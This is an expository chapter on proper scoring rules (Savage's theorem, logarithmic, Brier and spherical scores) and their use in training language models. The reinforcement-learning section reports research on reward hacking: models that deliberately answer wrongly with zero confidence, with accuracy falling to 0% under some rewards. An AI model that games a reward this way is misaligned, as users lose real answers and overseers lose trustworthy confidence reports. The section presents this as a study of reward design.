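Setting s = 0 splits the point equally between the two outcomes, while s = 1 treats a report of one half as a forecast of rain and s = −1 treats it as a forecast of a dry day. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.5 expects a score of 0.5 with any of these choices. Gneiting and Raftery use the equal split, and with more outcomes they divide the point among those tied for the highest probability. A slope outside the allowed range would make the rule improper. With s = 2, a report of one half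 would score 1.5 after rain and −0.5 after a dry day, so someone who believes the probability of rain is 0.9 would expect 1.3 from reporting one half but 0.9 from reporting 0.9.

A convex function with a kink can still give a strictly proper rule, so the kink does not explain why the zero-one score is not strictly proper. A sum of proper rules is proper, and it is strictly proper if at least one of them is. Adding the Brier score to the zero-one score therefore gives a strictly proper rule, even though its convex function still has a kink at one half. Under this rule, forecasters lose a little for small errors and an extra amount for errors that put them on the wrong side of one half.

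Rounding also creates kinks and straight stretches. Suppose a weather service rounds every report to the nearest of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and then pays according to the Brier score.

| Rounded report | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | −0.28 |

A forecaster choosing among these rows would switch from the first to the second at a belief of 0.35 and from the second to the third at 0.65. The service's rounding switches at the same two beliefs, so G is the maximum of three lines and the rounded rule is proper.

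The same rounding also makes the logarithmic score improper. Under that score, a forecaster choosing between 0.5 and 0.8 should switch to 0.8 at a belief of about 0.661, but the service switches at 0.65, so the expected score of an honest report drops from −0.693 to −0.708 as the belief passes 0.65. A convex function cannot jump in the interior of its domain, so the rule is improper, even though the slope on each side of the jump equals the difference between the scores for the two outcomes. A forecaster who believes 0.655 expects −0.701 from reporting that and −0.693 from reporting 0.6.

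### Infinite penalties at the edge

Savage's version of the theorem required finite scores. Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, notes that Savage excluded the logarithmic score on purpose. Later versions allow scores of −∞ mainly because the logarithmic score is so popular.

The convex function of the logarithmic score has no ordinary tangent at the edge of the simplex. For a yes/no event, its slope is log(p/(1 − p)), which falls to −∞ as p approaches 0, so only a vertical line can support the graph at p = 0. If we treat that line as a tangent, its height is 0 at p = 0 ("no") and −∞ at p = 1 ("yes"). These are the scores for calling the event impossible.

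With more outcomes, a supporting plane can be vertical in some directions and sloped in others. Waggoner describes such planes with extended-valued linear functions, which satisfy f(αx) = αf(x) and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) except where the sum would be ∞ − ∞. Waggoner proves that every such function can be built by a procedure that starts by choosing a direction. The function is +∞ if x points to the positive side and −∞ if it points to the negative side. If x lies on the boundary between the two sides, the procedure repeats inside that boundary, which has one dimension fewer. At some stage, an ordinary linear function gives the value for every remaining x.

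A forecast of (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the lamp rules out green. Any belief that gives green a positive probability lies on the side where the forecast's expected score is −∞. Beliefs that also rule out green lie on the boundary, where the expected score is log 0.5.

Waggoner proves that a convex function has a supporting plane of this extended kind at every point where it is finite, so every convex function that is finite on the simplex generates at least one scoring rule. All the rules it generates are proper, whichever subgradients the scorer chooses, and all are strictly proper if the function is strictly convex. Earlier statements of the theorem took a rule as given, so they did not show that every convex function has one.

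Extended subgradients also cover convex functions that jump at the boundary of their domain. In one of Waggoner's examples, a forecaster scores one point for each outcome that the forecast rules out, and −∞ if a ruled-out outcome occurs. For the lamp, G is 0 inside the triangle, 1 on its edges and 2 at its corners. A forecaster who is sure that green cannot happen gains a point by ruling it out, but would never do so if green had even a tiny chance, because the expected score would be −∞. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, since all forecasts that rule out nothing score 0. Adding the Brier score makes it strictly proper.

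The definition of regularity excludes certain infinite scores. If a report scored +∞ when some outcome occurred, everyone who thought that outcome possible would make that report. Waggoner's definition is slightly too broad. It excludes only +∞, so it admits a rule that gives a score of −∞ for every forecast and every outcome. No report has a higher expected score than the honest one under that rule, but the rule has no finite G. Gneiting and Raftery's definition excludes this rule because it allows −∞ only for outcomes given probability 0.

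To avoid infinite penalties, a scorer might put a floor of log 0.01 under the logarithmic score, but this makes the rule improper. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.98 expects a score of −0.098 from reporting 0.98 and −0.092 from reporting 1, because if the event doesn't happen, a report of 1 now scores the same as a report of 0.99. Reporting 1 beats honesty only for beliefs above about 0.973, so testing a grid of beliefs from 0.1 to 0.9 would miss the problem. The slope check finds it, because for reports above 0.99 the slope of G exceeds the difference between the scores for the two outcomes by exactly 1.

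Limiting the reports instead of the penalty avoids the problem. If the scorer accepts only reports from 0.01 to 0.99 and applies the ordinary logarithmic score, honesty is still best for every belief in that range. Someone who believes 0.999 reports 0.99, because their expected score rises as the report increases to 0.99. The choice of subgradient needs more care here than on the full simplex. The graph of G ends at 0.99, so a vertical line supports it there, but using that line would give a score of +∞ for rain. Waggoner shows that when the permitted reports are only part of the simplex, some convex functions generate no regular rule, and others generate one only for certain choices of subgradient.

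### The older form of the theorem

McCarthy, and later Hendrickson and Buehler, used a different formula, in which the score is the gradient of G and nothing else. For this to work, G must extend from probability vectors to all vectors of positive numbers by the rule

G(x) = s G(x/s), where s = x_1 + … + x_m,

so that doubling x doubles G(x). Euler's theorem on such functions says that ⟨∇G(p), p⟩ = G(p). Two of the three terms in G(p) − ⟨∇G(p), p⟩ + G′_i(p) then cancel, leaving S(p, i) = G′_i(p).

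The extension of the sum of squares is Σ_j x_j²/s. Its derivative with respect to x_i is 2x_i/s − Σ_j x_j²/s², which on the simplex is the Brier score, 2p_i − Σ_j p_j². Without the division by s, the gradient would be 2p_i, which is twice the linear score. Bao and Takatsu warn against omitting this division, and Ovcharov states the general condition: the gradient of G is a proper score belonging to G exactly when ⟨∇G(p), p⟩ = G(p) for every forecast. The length of the vector, √(Σ_j p_j²), meets this condition without modification, so its gradient, p_i/√(Σ_j p_j²), is a proper rule, called the spherical score.

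Waggoner recounts that Marschak objected in 1959 that the logarithmic score, log p_i, is not the gradient of Σ_j p_j log p_j, which is log p_i + 1. Hendrickson and Buehler replied that the score is the gradient of that function's extension, Σ_j x_j log(x_j/s), where s = Σ_j x_j. Differentiating the extension and setting x = p gives log p_i.

Savage's form is easier to use for building a rule, because it works with any convex function on the simplex, with no need to extend the function first. But the older form allows forecasts that don't add up to 1. Odds of 3 to 1 to 1 receive the same score as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the older form suits statistical models that give probabilities only up to an unknown constant.

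In the older form, the extended function is linear along every ray from the origin, so it is never strictly convex as a whole. For strict propriety, Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, therefore requires strict convexity only on the simplex. Forbes's statement of the theorem mistakenly requires G(p) ≥ S(p, q), where the left side should be G(q). The Brier score violates the inequality as stated, because a forecast of 0.6 has G(p) = 0.52 but scores 0.68 when the event is certain.

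### Six scores and the same weather forecasts

Gneiting and Raftery's study of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest shows how misleading an improper rule can be. The University of Washington made each 48-hour forecast of sea-level pressure by running one weather model five times, with starting conditions from a different weather centre each time. The average of the five runs had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread among the runs was only 2.13 millibars, so the runs were closer to one another than to the observed pressure.

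In Gneiting and Raftery's bell-curve forecasts, the standard deviation is r times this spread, so the ratio of 3.30 to 2.13 suggests an r of about 1.55. The table gives the value of r that had the best average score under each of six rules.

| Score | What it rewards | Proper? | Best r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Log of the density at the observed pressure | Yes | 2.41 |
| Quadratic | Twice that density, minus the integral of the squared density | Yes | 2.18 |
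| Spherical | That density, divided by the square root of the same integral | Yes | 1.84 |
| CRPS | Low Brier loss for "pressure at most x", over all x | Yes | 1.62 |
| Linear | The density at the observed pressure | No | 0.05 |
| Probability | Probability within 1 millibar of the observed pressure | No | 0.02 |

Like the proper scoring rules, a check that uses no scoring rule indicates that the curve should be wider than the spread of the runs. In this check, r had to be 1.78 for the middle 50% of the curve to contain 50% of the observations, and 2.11 for the middle 90% to contain 90% of them.

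The best curves under the two improper rules are far too narrow. At r = 0.05 and the typical spread, their standard deviation is about 0.11 millibars, roughly a thirtieth of the typical error. The middle 90% of each curve extends less than 0.2 millibars to either side of its centre. If the errors followed a bell curve, only about 4% of the observations would fall within that range.

Both rules fail because they are linear in the forecast. The score of a mixture of densities is the average of its components' scores, so it can never exceed the best of them. A wide bell curve is a mixture of narrow ones with different centres. The best of these is centred where the observations are most concentrated, so a forecaster always gains by reporting it instead of the wide curve.

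Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger had used the probability score in 1999 to assess sets of forecasts like these. An analyst who relied on it here would have concluded that the average of the five runs was almost exactly right.

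## Choosing the convex function

Every strictly proper rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, so the choice of rule affects only how wrong forecasts are ranked, and in practice nearly every forecast is wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. The ranking depends on the convex function because that function determines how heavily the rule penalizes each kind of error.

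### A rule as a collection of decisions

For a yes/no event, the second derivative of G has a practical meaning. Suppose a trader must decide whether to cover a market stall. Covering it on a dry day costs t, and leaving it open on a rainy day costs 1 − t, with units chosen so that the two costs sum to 1. If the chance of rain is p, covering costs (1 − p)t on average and leaving it open costs p(1 − t). Covering is cheaper exactly when p is above t, so t is the trader's threshold.

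Now let many traders with different thresholds act on the same forecast p, and let w(t) be the weight of traders with threshold t. If it rains, everyone with a threshold above p left the stall open and lost 1 − t. If it stays dry, everyone with a threshold below p covered it for nothing and lost t. The total losses are

If a forecaster gives rain a probability of p, the loss is ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) w(t) dt when it rains and ∫ from 0 to p of t w(t) dt when it stays dry, where w is the second derivative of the convex function.

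Every smooth proper rule has this form. Differentiating S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p) gives

S′(p, 1) = (1 − p)G″(p) and S′(p, 0) = −pG″(p).

Integrating back from the perfect forecast in each case gives

S(p, 1) = S(1, 1) − ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) G″(t) dt,

S(p, 0) = S(0, 0) − ∫ from 0 to p of t G″(t) dt.

These are the traders' losses with w(t) = G″(t). Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild continuity conditions, every proper rule for a yes/no event is a mixture of this kind. A kink in G puts positive weight on a single threshold. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight.

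The derivation gives the weight as G″, which is nonnegative when G is convex, but Gneiting and Raftery print it as −G″ in their 2005 technical report. The minus sign would suit a concave function, such as the 2p(1 − p) they give for the Brier score, but their theorem requires a convex one. For the logarithmic score, the same paragraph of the report uses the convex function p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), for which −G″ is negative.

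Squared error on a yes/no event, (p − y)², has the constant weight 2. The logarithmic score has weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. The cubic has weight 6t, and the zero-one score has all its weight at the threshold of one half.

The earlier formula for the divergence, the integral from p to q of (q − t)G″(t), is the traders' total expected loss from a forecast of p when the truth is q. The forecast misleads only the traders whose thresholds t lie between p and q, and each loses |q − t| on average.

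If we know who will use the forecasts, we can choose the weights to match. A town for which a needless evacuation costs one ninth as much as an unannounced flood has a threshold of 0.1. If every user's threshold is below 0.2, weight above 0.2 penalizes errors that affect nobody. Keeping a little weight there is still necessary, because without it forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 would get the same score whatever happened, and the rule would no longer be strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel report that Buja and colleagues argued in 2005 for fitting rules to the relative costs of errors, and that Johnstone and colleagues later fitted them to a decision-maker's utility function.

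Without such knowledge, no choice of weights is neutral. Squared error gives every threshold t the same weight, while the logarithmic score spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), because its weight at t, 1/(t(1 − t)), is the derivative of the log-odds. The logarithmic score therefore gives the thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 the same total weight as those from 0.9 to about 0.988, since the odds rise ninefold over each range, from 1 to 9 and from 9 to 81.

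### The spherical score

The spherical score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to Roby's work in psychology in 1964, comes from the length of the forecast vector,

G(p) = ‖p‖ = √(p_1² + … + p_m²).

Its slopes are p_j/‖p‖, so ⟨∇G(p), p⟩ = Σ_j p_j²/‖p‖ = ‖p‖. The tangent formula then gives

S(p, i) = ‖p‖ + p_i/‖p‖ − ‖p‖ = p_i/‖p‖.

The expected spherical score is ⟨q, p⟩/‖p‖, which equals ‖q‖ times the cosine of the angle between the forecast p and the truth q. It is highest when the two vectors point the same way. Only one probability vector lies in each direction, so the rule is strictly proper. The spherical divergence depends on the angle between the vectors, while the Brier divergence measures the distance between them.

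For a yes/no event, differentiating √(p² + (1 − p)²) twice gives a weight of (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2), which is largest at t = 1/2. Relative to squared error, the spherical score therefore puts more weight on probabilities near 1/2, while the logarithmic score puts more on those near 0 and 1.

| Threshold t | Logarithmic weight | Squared-error weight | Spherical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |
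| 0.1 | 11.1 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 2 | 1.00 |

The next table gives each rule's loss when an event happens. The spherical loss is 1 minus the spherical score. Only the relative sizes of the losses within each column matter, because multiplying a rule by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks forecasts.

| Probability given to the event | Logarithmic loss | Squared error | Spherical loss |
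|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.810 | 0.890 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Each tenfold cut in the probability given to the outcome that occurred adds 2.30 to the logarithmic loss. A cut from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 0.018 to the squared error, which cannot exceed 1.

With three or more outcomes, the Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the forecaster divided probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. If the first of three outcomes happens, a forecast of (0.40, 0.60, 0) has a better logarithmic score than (0.38, 0.31, 0.31), −0.916 against −0.968, because it gave that outcome more probability. But the second forecast has the better Brier score, written as a reward (0.423 against 0.280), and the better spherical score (0.655 against 0.555), because the first forecast put 0.60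 on a single outcome that didn't happen.

### A case where the ranking reverses

Take a long run of events that happen 90% of the time. One forecaster always says 0.9999 and another always says 0.5.

| Forecast | Squared error | Logarithmic loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.094 |
| 0.9999 | 0.100 | 0.921 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.293 |

Squared error and the spherical score rank the overconfident forecaster well ahead of the one who says 0.5, but the logarithmic score reverses that order. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because these are long-run averages. The reversal also depends on how extreme the forecast is. A forecaster who always said 0.999 would have a logarithmic loss of 0.692 and narrowly beat the one who says 0.5.

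The traders' thresholds explain why. A forecast of 0.9999 misleads people with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.9999, and a forecast of 0.5 misleads those between 0.5 and 0.9. The logarithmic score gives the first group about 3.2 times the total weight of the second, whereas squared error gives it a quarter of the second group's weight. Someone who should skip a safety check only when at least 99% sure that the equipment works is better off with the forecaster who says 0.5, but someone who needs to be only 60% sure is better off with the one who says 0.9999.

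### Is the logarithm too sensitive to small probabilities?

In a 1998 paper, Selten criticised the logarithmic score for being unbounded and for reacting strongly to small changes in a forecast. He also gave axioms that single out the Brier score.

For example, suppose an event has a probability of one in a thousand and a forecaster says one in a million. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.0059. For a forecast of 55% when the true probability is 50%, the divergence is 0.0050, so the logarithmic score treats the error about the rare event as slightly worse. The squared error is 0.000001 for the rare event and 0.0025 for the other forecast, about 2,500 times as large. If the forecaster rounds one in a million down to zero, the divergence becomes infinite, though hardly anyone would act differently.

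A single event can also decide a contest under the logarithmic score. A forecaster who beats a rival by an average of 0.01 points per event leads by 10 points after a thousand events. If the leader then gives a probability of one in a million to an event that happens, and the rival gives it one half, the leader loses 13.8 points and the rival loses 0.7, which puts the rival ahead.

Some people need to tell very small probabilities apart. An insurer who mistakes a one-in-a-thousand risk for a one-in-a-million risk charges a thousandth of the right premium. A scoring rule that barely penalizes this error suits users who never act on probabilities that small, but it would be a poor guide for the insurer.

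Another reply is that the logarithmic score measures evidence. When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability of one in a thousand gains a likelihood ratio of 1,000 over one who gave it one in a million. No test of which of two sets of probabilities produced the data is more powerful, at the same false-alarm rate, than one based on the likelihood ratio. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference in total logarithmic scores. In the example above, the honest forecaster's expected lead equals its standard error after about 1,400 events under the logarithmic score and about 4,000 under squared error.

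Both replies assume that forecasters mean their small probabilities literally. If a forecast of zero is often a typing error or a rounding habit, a rule with an infinite penalty mostly measures those errors and habits. The usual remedy, a floor under the score, makes the rule improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, has a Brier reward, which needs no floor, and a logarithmic option, which replaces any probability below 0.001 with 0.001 before taking the logarithm. The paper acknowledges that this makes the logarithmic option improper.

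Selten's objection seems right for contests between people, where one careless forecast can outweigh a season of good ones, but it seems weaker when the purpose of the forecast is to estimate small probabilities.

### What a small excess loss guarantees

A modeller who doesn't know which decisions people will base on a forecast might look for a rule whose divergence also limits the others. For yes/no events, the logarithmic score does this for a large class. Compare the weight of another rule with the logarithm's by taking their ratio, G″(t) · t(1 − t). If this ratio never exceeds some constant C, then

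D(q, p) ≤ C × (Kullback–Leibler divergence),

because both divergences add up |q − t| times the weight over the same thresholds. For squared error the ratio is 2t(1 − t), which is at most one half. For the spherical score C is about 0.71, and for the cubic it is about 0.89.

Painsky and Wornell proved a bound of this kind for every proper yes/no loss that is smooth and convex in the forecast, with a constant that depends on G″(1/2). The weights give a short proof. If the loss is convex in the forecast, (1 − t)G″(t) never increases with t and tG″(t) never decreases. So (1 − t)G″(t) is at most ½G″(1/2) when t is above one half, and tG″(t) is at most ½G″(1/2) when t is below one half. The remaining factor, t in the first case and 1 − t in the second, is at most 1, so t(1 − t)G″(t) is at most ½G″(1/2) and C = ½G″(1/2) is always large enough.

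The bound doesn't hold in reverse, so a model with a small excess squared error may be far from the best possible under the logarithmic score. For example, if the true probability is 0.001 and the forecast is 0, the squared-error divergence is one millionth and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. A model with a small excess logarithmic loss is close to the best possible under all these rules, but the bound is of little use when that excess is large, as it may be if no available model fits the data well.

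A small excess loss can still leave a larger error in the probabilities. Under squared error the excess is (q − p)², so an excess of 0.0001 means an error of 0.01, and halving the error means cutting the excess to a quarter. Bao and Takatsu prove that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses and any number of outcomes, no guaranteed bound on the error can shrink faster than the square root of the excess. This is roughly because a convex function has a finite second derivative at almost every point, and near such a point the divergence is about ½G″ times the squared error.

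Under some rules, the forecast error shrinks more slowly than the square root of the excess loss. For the cubic, the divergence is (q − p)²(q + 2p), which equals 2p³ when the event is impossible. An excess loss of one in a million then allows a forecast of 0.008, compared with 0.001 under squared error. The rate is slower there because the cubic's weight, 6t, is zero at t = 0. Rules whose weight stays above some positive constant, such as the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores, attain the square-root rate everywhere.

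Bao and Takatsu are interested in how people use the probabilities, such as to pick the likelier outcome. For a yes/no event, choosing based on the forecast p instead of the true probability q lowers accuracy by at most 2|q − p|, so a bound on the error in the probabilities also bounds the loss of accuracy.

### Why squared error trains slowly

A model that predicts a yes/no event usually computes a real number z and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), whose derivative is p(1 − p). Under a loss with weight G″, the derivative of the loss in p is (p − y)G″(p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. By the chain rule, the gradient in z is

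(p − y) · G″(p) · p(1 − p).

The product of the last two factors is the ratio of weights from the previous bound. For the logarithmic loss this product is 1, leaving p − y. For squared error it is 2p(1 − p), which is nearly zero when p is close to 0 or 1.

| Forecast when the event happens | Gradient, logarithmic loss | Gradient, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.100 | −0.018 |
| 0.5 | −0.500 | −0.250 |
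| 0.1 | −0.900 | −0.162 |
| 0.01 | −0.990 | −0.020 |
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.002 |

Squared error pushes a forecast of 0.01 upwards about as gently as a forecast of 0.9, although the first is badly wrong and the second nearly right. Suppose training moves z at a speed equal to the size of the gradient. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 then takes 5.6 units of time under the logarithmic loss and 58 under squared error. Starting from 0.001, the times are 7.9 and 511. Squared error is therefore about 10 times slower in the first case and 65 times slower in the second, so no single increase in the learning rate would make it match the logarithmic loss in both. The slow response is an advantage if the confident forecast was right and the outcome was recorded incorrectly.

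### Language models trained with the Brier and spherical scores

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, tried both alternatives on language models. Computing either score for whole texts is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible text, so they scored each next-token forecast separately, which requires a sum only over the vocabulary. If every next-token forecast is right, the distribution over texts is also right.

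Shao and colleagues trained models from scratch for English–German and English–French translation and for summarising news articles. On all three tasks, models trained with the logarithmic score learned fastest and ended with the best results, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. They suggest this is because the logarithmic score has larger gradients early in training and because they took the training settings from earlier work that used the logarithmic score.

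The sizes of the first gradients fit this order. An untrained model gives each of V tokens a probability of about 1/V. The gradient for the token that occurs is then close to 1 under the logarithmic score, about 1/√V under the spherical score and about 2/V under the Brier score. With a vocabulary of 32,000, roughly the size used in the translation experiment, these are 1, 0.006 and 0.00006. Common optimisers rescale small gradients, so the practical gap must be much narrower. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of gradient size from that of the borrowed settings.

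Results improved when Shao and colleagues began with the logarithmic score and switched to the Brier or spherical score near the end, keeping the total number of training steps the same. For English–German, they switched for the last 50,000 of 200,000 steps. BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and 28.07 with the spherical score. For English–French, it rose from 41.92 to 42.50 with the Brier score and 42.09 with the spherical score.

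They also changed the loss while teaching two existing models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples.

| Model and loss | Average BLEU over four translation tasks |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, logarithmic | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, Brier | 20.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, spherical | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, logarithmic | 20.7 |
| LLaMA-13B, Brier | 22.4 |
| LLaMA-13B, spherical | 22.1 |

These gains don't show that the probabilities became more accurate. During the switch on English–German, the models' logarithmic score fell markedly while BLEU rose. The translations came from beam search, which looks for one highly probable text, so BLEU depends mostly on the model's top choices. A loss that ignores small probabilities can improve those choices while making the rest of the distribution worse.

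Another of their experiments shows the same insensitivity to small probabilities. Label smoothing, a common technique, trains a model to reserve a little probability for every token. In an example where the model should spread 10% of its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the penalty for reserving none is infinite under the logarithmic score, 0.0099 under the Brier score and 0.0001 under the spherical score. On ten small translation datasets, switching a smoothed model to the smoothed Brier score lowered average BLEU slightly, from 33.91 to 33.80. When Shao and colleagues added a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability was too low, BLEU rose to 34.49. They had cited Selten's complaint about the logarithm as their reason for looking at other scores, but here they needed its sensitivity to small probabilities.

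Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, found a similar split in a different kind of model. A language flow starts from random noise and gradually refines a whole passage at once. At each step it forecasts every token and averages the tokens' vectors, weighted by the forecast probabilities. One existing loss is the squared distance between that average and the correct token's vector. This loss is proper, and its convex function is the squared length of the average vector, but it is not strictly proper. With about 50,000 tokens and vectors of only 768 numbers, many forecasts that the Brier loss distinguishes produce the same average.

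Jiang and colleagues trained the same pretrained models for another 100,000 updates under each loss, with three runs per loss. In the versions compared here, the token vectors were frozen. They measured the quality of the generated text by its perplexity under a separate model, GPT-2 large, and the fit to real text by two estimates of the flow model's own perplexity. Lower is better on all three measures.

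| Training text and loss | Generated text | Real text, first estimate | Real text, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, cross-entropy | 53.6 | 38.4 | 28.3 |
| Web pages, vector distance | 43.7 | 40.4 | 27.3 |
| Web pages, Brier | 34.9 | 41.6 | 27.2 |
| News, cross-entropy | 89.9 | 46.4 | 33.5 |
| News, vector distance | 83.6 | 54.4 | 35.4 |
| News, Brier | 80.1 | 55.5 | 35.4 |

The Brier loss scored best on generated text in both cases, but it fitted real text worse than cross-entropy in three of the four comparisons. GPT-2 gives a low perplexity to text that is merely predictable, so the first column alone doesn't show that the writing improved. On web pages, the two estimates for real text rank the three losses in opposite orders.

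### Scoring confidence in reinforcement learning

In the experiments so far, the model forecasts something it can't change. But a model that answers a question and then states its confidence can make that confidence accurate by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of zero.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed a reward to prevent this. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. If an answer has probability c of being right and the model reports c, the expected reward is

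c − c(1 − c) = c².

This rises with c, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

With the logarithmic score in place of squared error, the expected reward is c + c log c + (1 − c) log(1 − c). For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, this is −0.31, which is lower than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculate that the deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever c is below about 0.648. This is why Damani and colleagues require a bounded score, which ensures that a large enough reward for correctness can always outweigh any gain in confidence score from being wrong.

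Boundedness is sufficient but not necessary. Let G(c) be the expected total reward for an answer with probability c when the model reports c. The incentive is right whenever G increases with c. Since G is convex, its slope only has to be nonnegative at zero. The logarithmic score fails because its slope at zero is minus infinity, which no fixed reward for correctness can offset. Tan and colleagues give a rule where the reward is c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1, but the slope of G is −log(1 − c), which is never negative.

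They also connect these rewards to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Averaging the quiz's scores over t, and adding fixed amounts that favour correct answers, produces exactly the rewards under which sabotage never increases the expected reward. This is Schervish's mixture, with the choice of whether to answer replacing the choice of whether to cover the stall.

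Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on them |
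|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that claimed certainty every time would get the calibration errors in the first row. The improvement came mainly from the reward, since the model trained for correctness alone still had a calibration error of 0.34 when given the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty. Even so, an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is large. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

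Tan and colleagues then looked for sabotage in practice. The table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model after training with different rewards. The last two columns are for a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs.

| Training reward | Hard maths (BigMath) | Easy maths (DeepMath) | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
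| Correctness and Brier | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × logarithmic | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier term doubled, the expected reward is c(2c − 1), so sabotage earns more than an honest attempt whenever c is below one half. This range is narrower than under the logarithmic reward, and the doubled Brier term did less damage on the questions with missing paragraphs. The losses were proportionally greatest on hard questions, where an honest attempt earns least. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

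The small logarithmic term was harmless. In theory, it makes sabotage attractive only when the chance of being right is below 1 in 203. Tan and colleagues suggest keeping the stated confidence between 1/203 and 202/203, which removes that incentive. So an unbounded score can work if the payer limits the reports or gives the score a small weight.

The unbounded rule with slope −log(1 − c) gives no incentive for sabotage, but the same model trained with it reached only 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, 20 points lower than when trained for correctness alone.

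Tan and colleagues also chose the convex function to push errors in a particular direction. If the weight G″ rises with the threshold, overstating a probability is penalized more than understating it by the same amount, because the overstatement spans thresholds with larger weights. This is why, under the cubic, a report of 0.9 scored worse than a report of 0.5 when the truth was 0.7. Falling weights penalize understatement more. In experiments on three small models, rewards with falling weights tended to produce more overconfident models than rewards with rising weights. The exception was one model on DeepMath, which often failed to give its answers in the required format. All these rewards have the same best report, so the differences must come from how training handles the errors that remain.

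## Continuous outcomes and models that can only be sampled

Tomorrow's temperature can take any value in a range, so a forecaster can't list a probability for each outcome and usually gives a density instead. The tangent construction works for densities, with integrals in place of sums. Proper rules also exist for models that supply a density only up to an unknown constant, and for models that supply only random draws.

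### From sums to integrals

Take a convex function φ of a single number, apply it to the height of the density at every point, and add up the results:

G(p) = ∫ φ(p(x)) dx.

The gradient of G at p is now a function of the outcome, with slope φ′(p(x)) at each x. If y is the observed value, the tangent formula becomes

S(p, y) = G(p) + φ′(p(y)) − ∫ φ′(p(x)) p(x) dx.

For φ(t) = t log t, the slope is log p(x) + 1. The two integrals of p log p cancel, as do the two 1s, which leaves log p(y), the log density at the observed value. For φ(t) = t², the slope is 2p(x), and the formula gives the quadratic score,

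S(p, y) = 2p(y) − ∫ p(x)² dx,

whose divergence is ∫ (q(x) − p(x))² dx.

When the list of outcomes is finite, a forecast that gives one outcome probability 1 is a corner of the simplex and earns the best possible score if that outcome occurs. A forecast that gives a single real number probability 1 has no density, and the log score of a bell curve centred on the observed value rises without limit as the curve narrows. A single log density is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It also depends on the units, since switching from metres to millimetres lowers every log density by log 1,000, or about 6.9.

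This shift doesn't affect comparisons, because it is the same for every forecast. A nonlinear change of scale, such as forecasting the logarithm of rainfall instead of rainfall, also changes the logarithmic score by an amount that depends only on the outcome. The quadratic score lacks this property. Suppose 1.5 mm of rain falls. A flat density from 1 to 2.6 mm scores 0.625 and a flat density from 0 to 2 mm scores 0.5. If we restate both forecasts as densities for the logarithm of rainfall, they score 0.75 and 1.0, so the ranking reverses.

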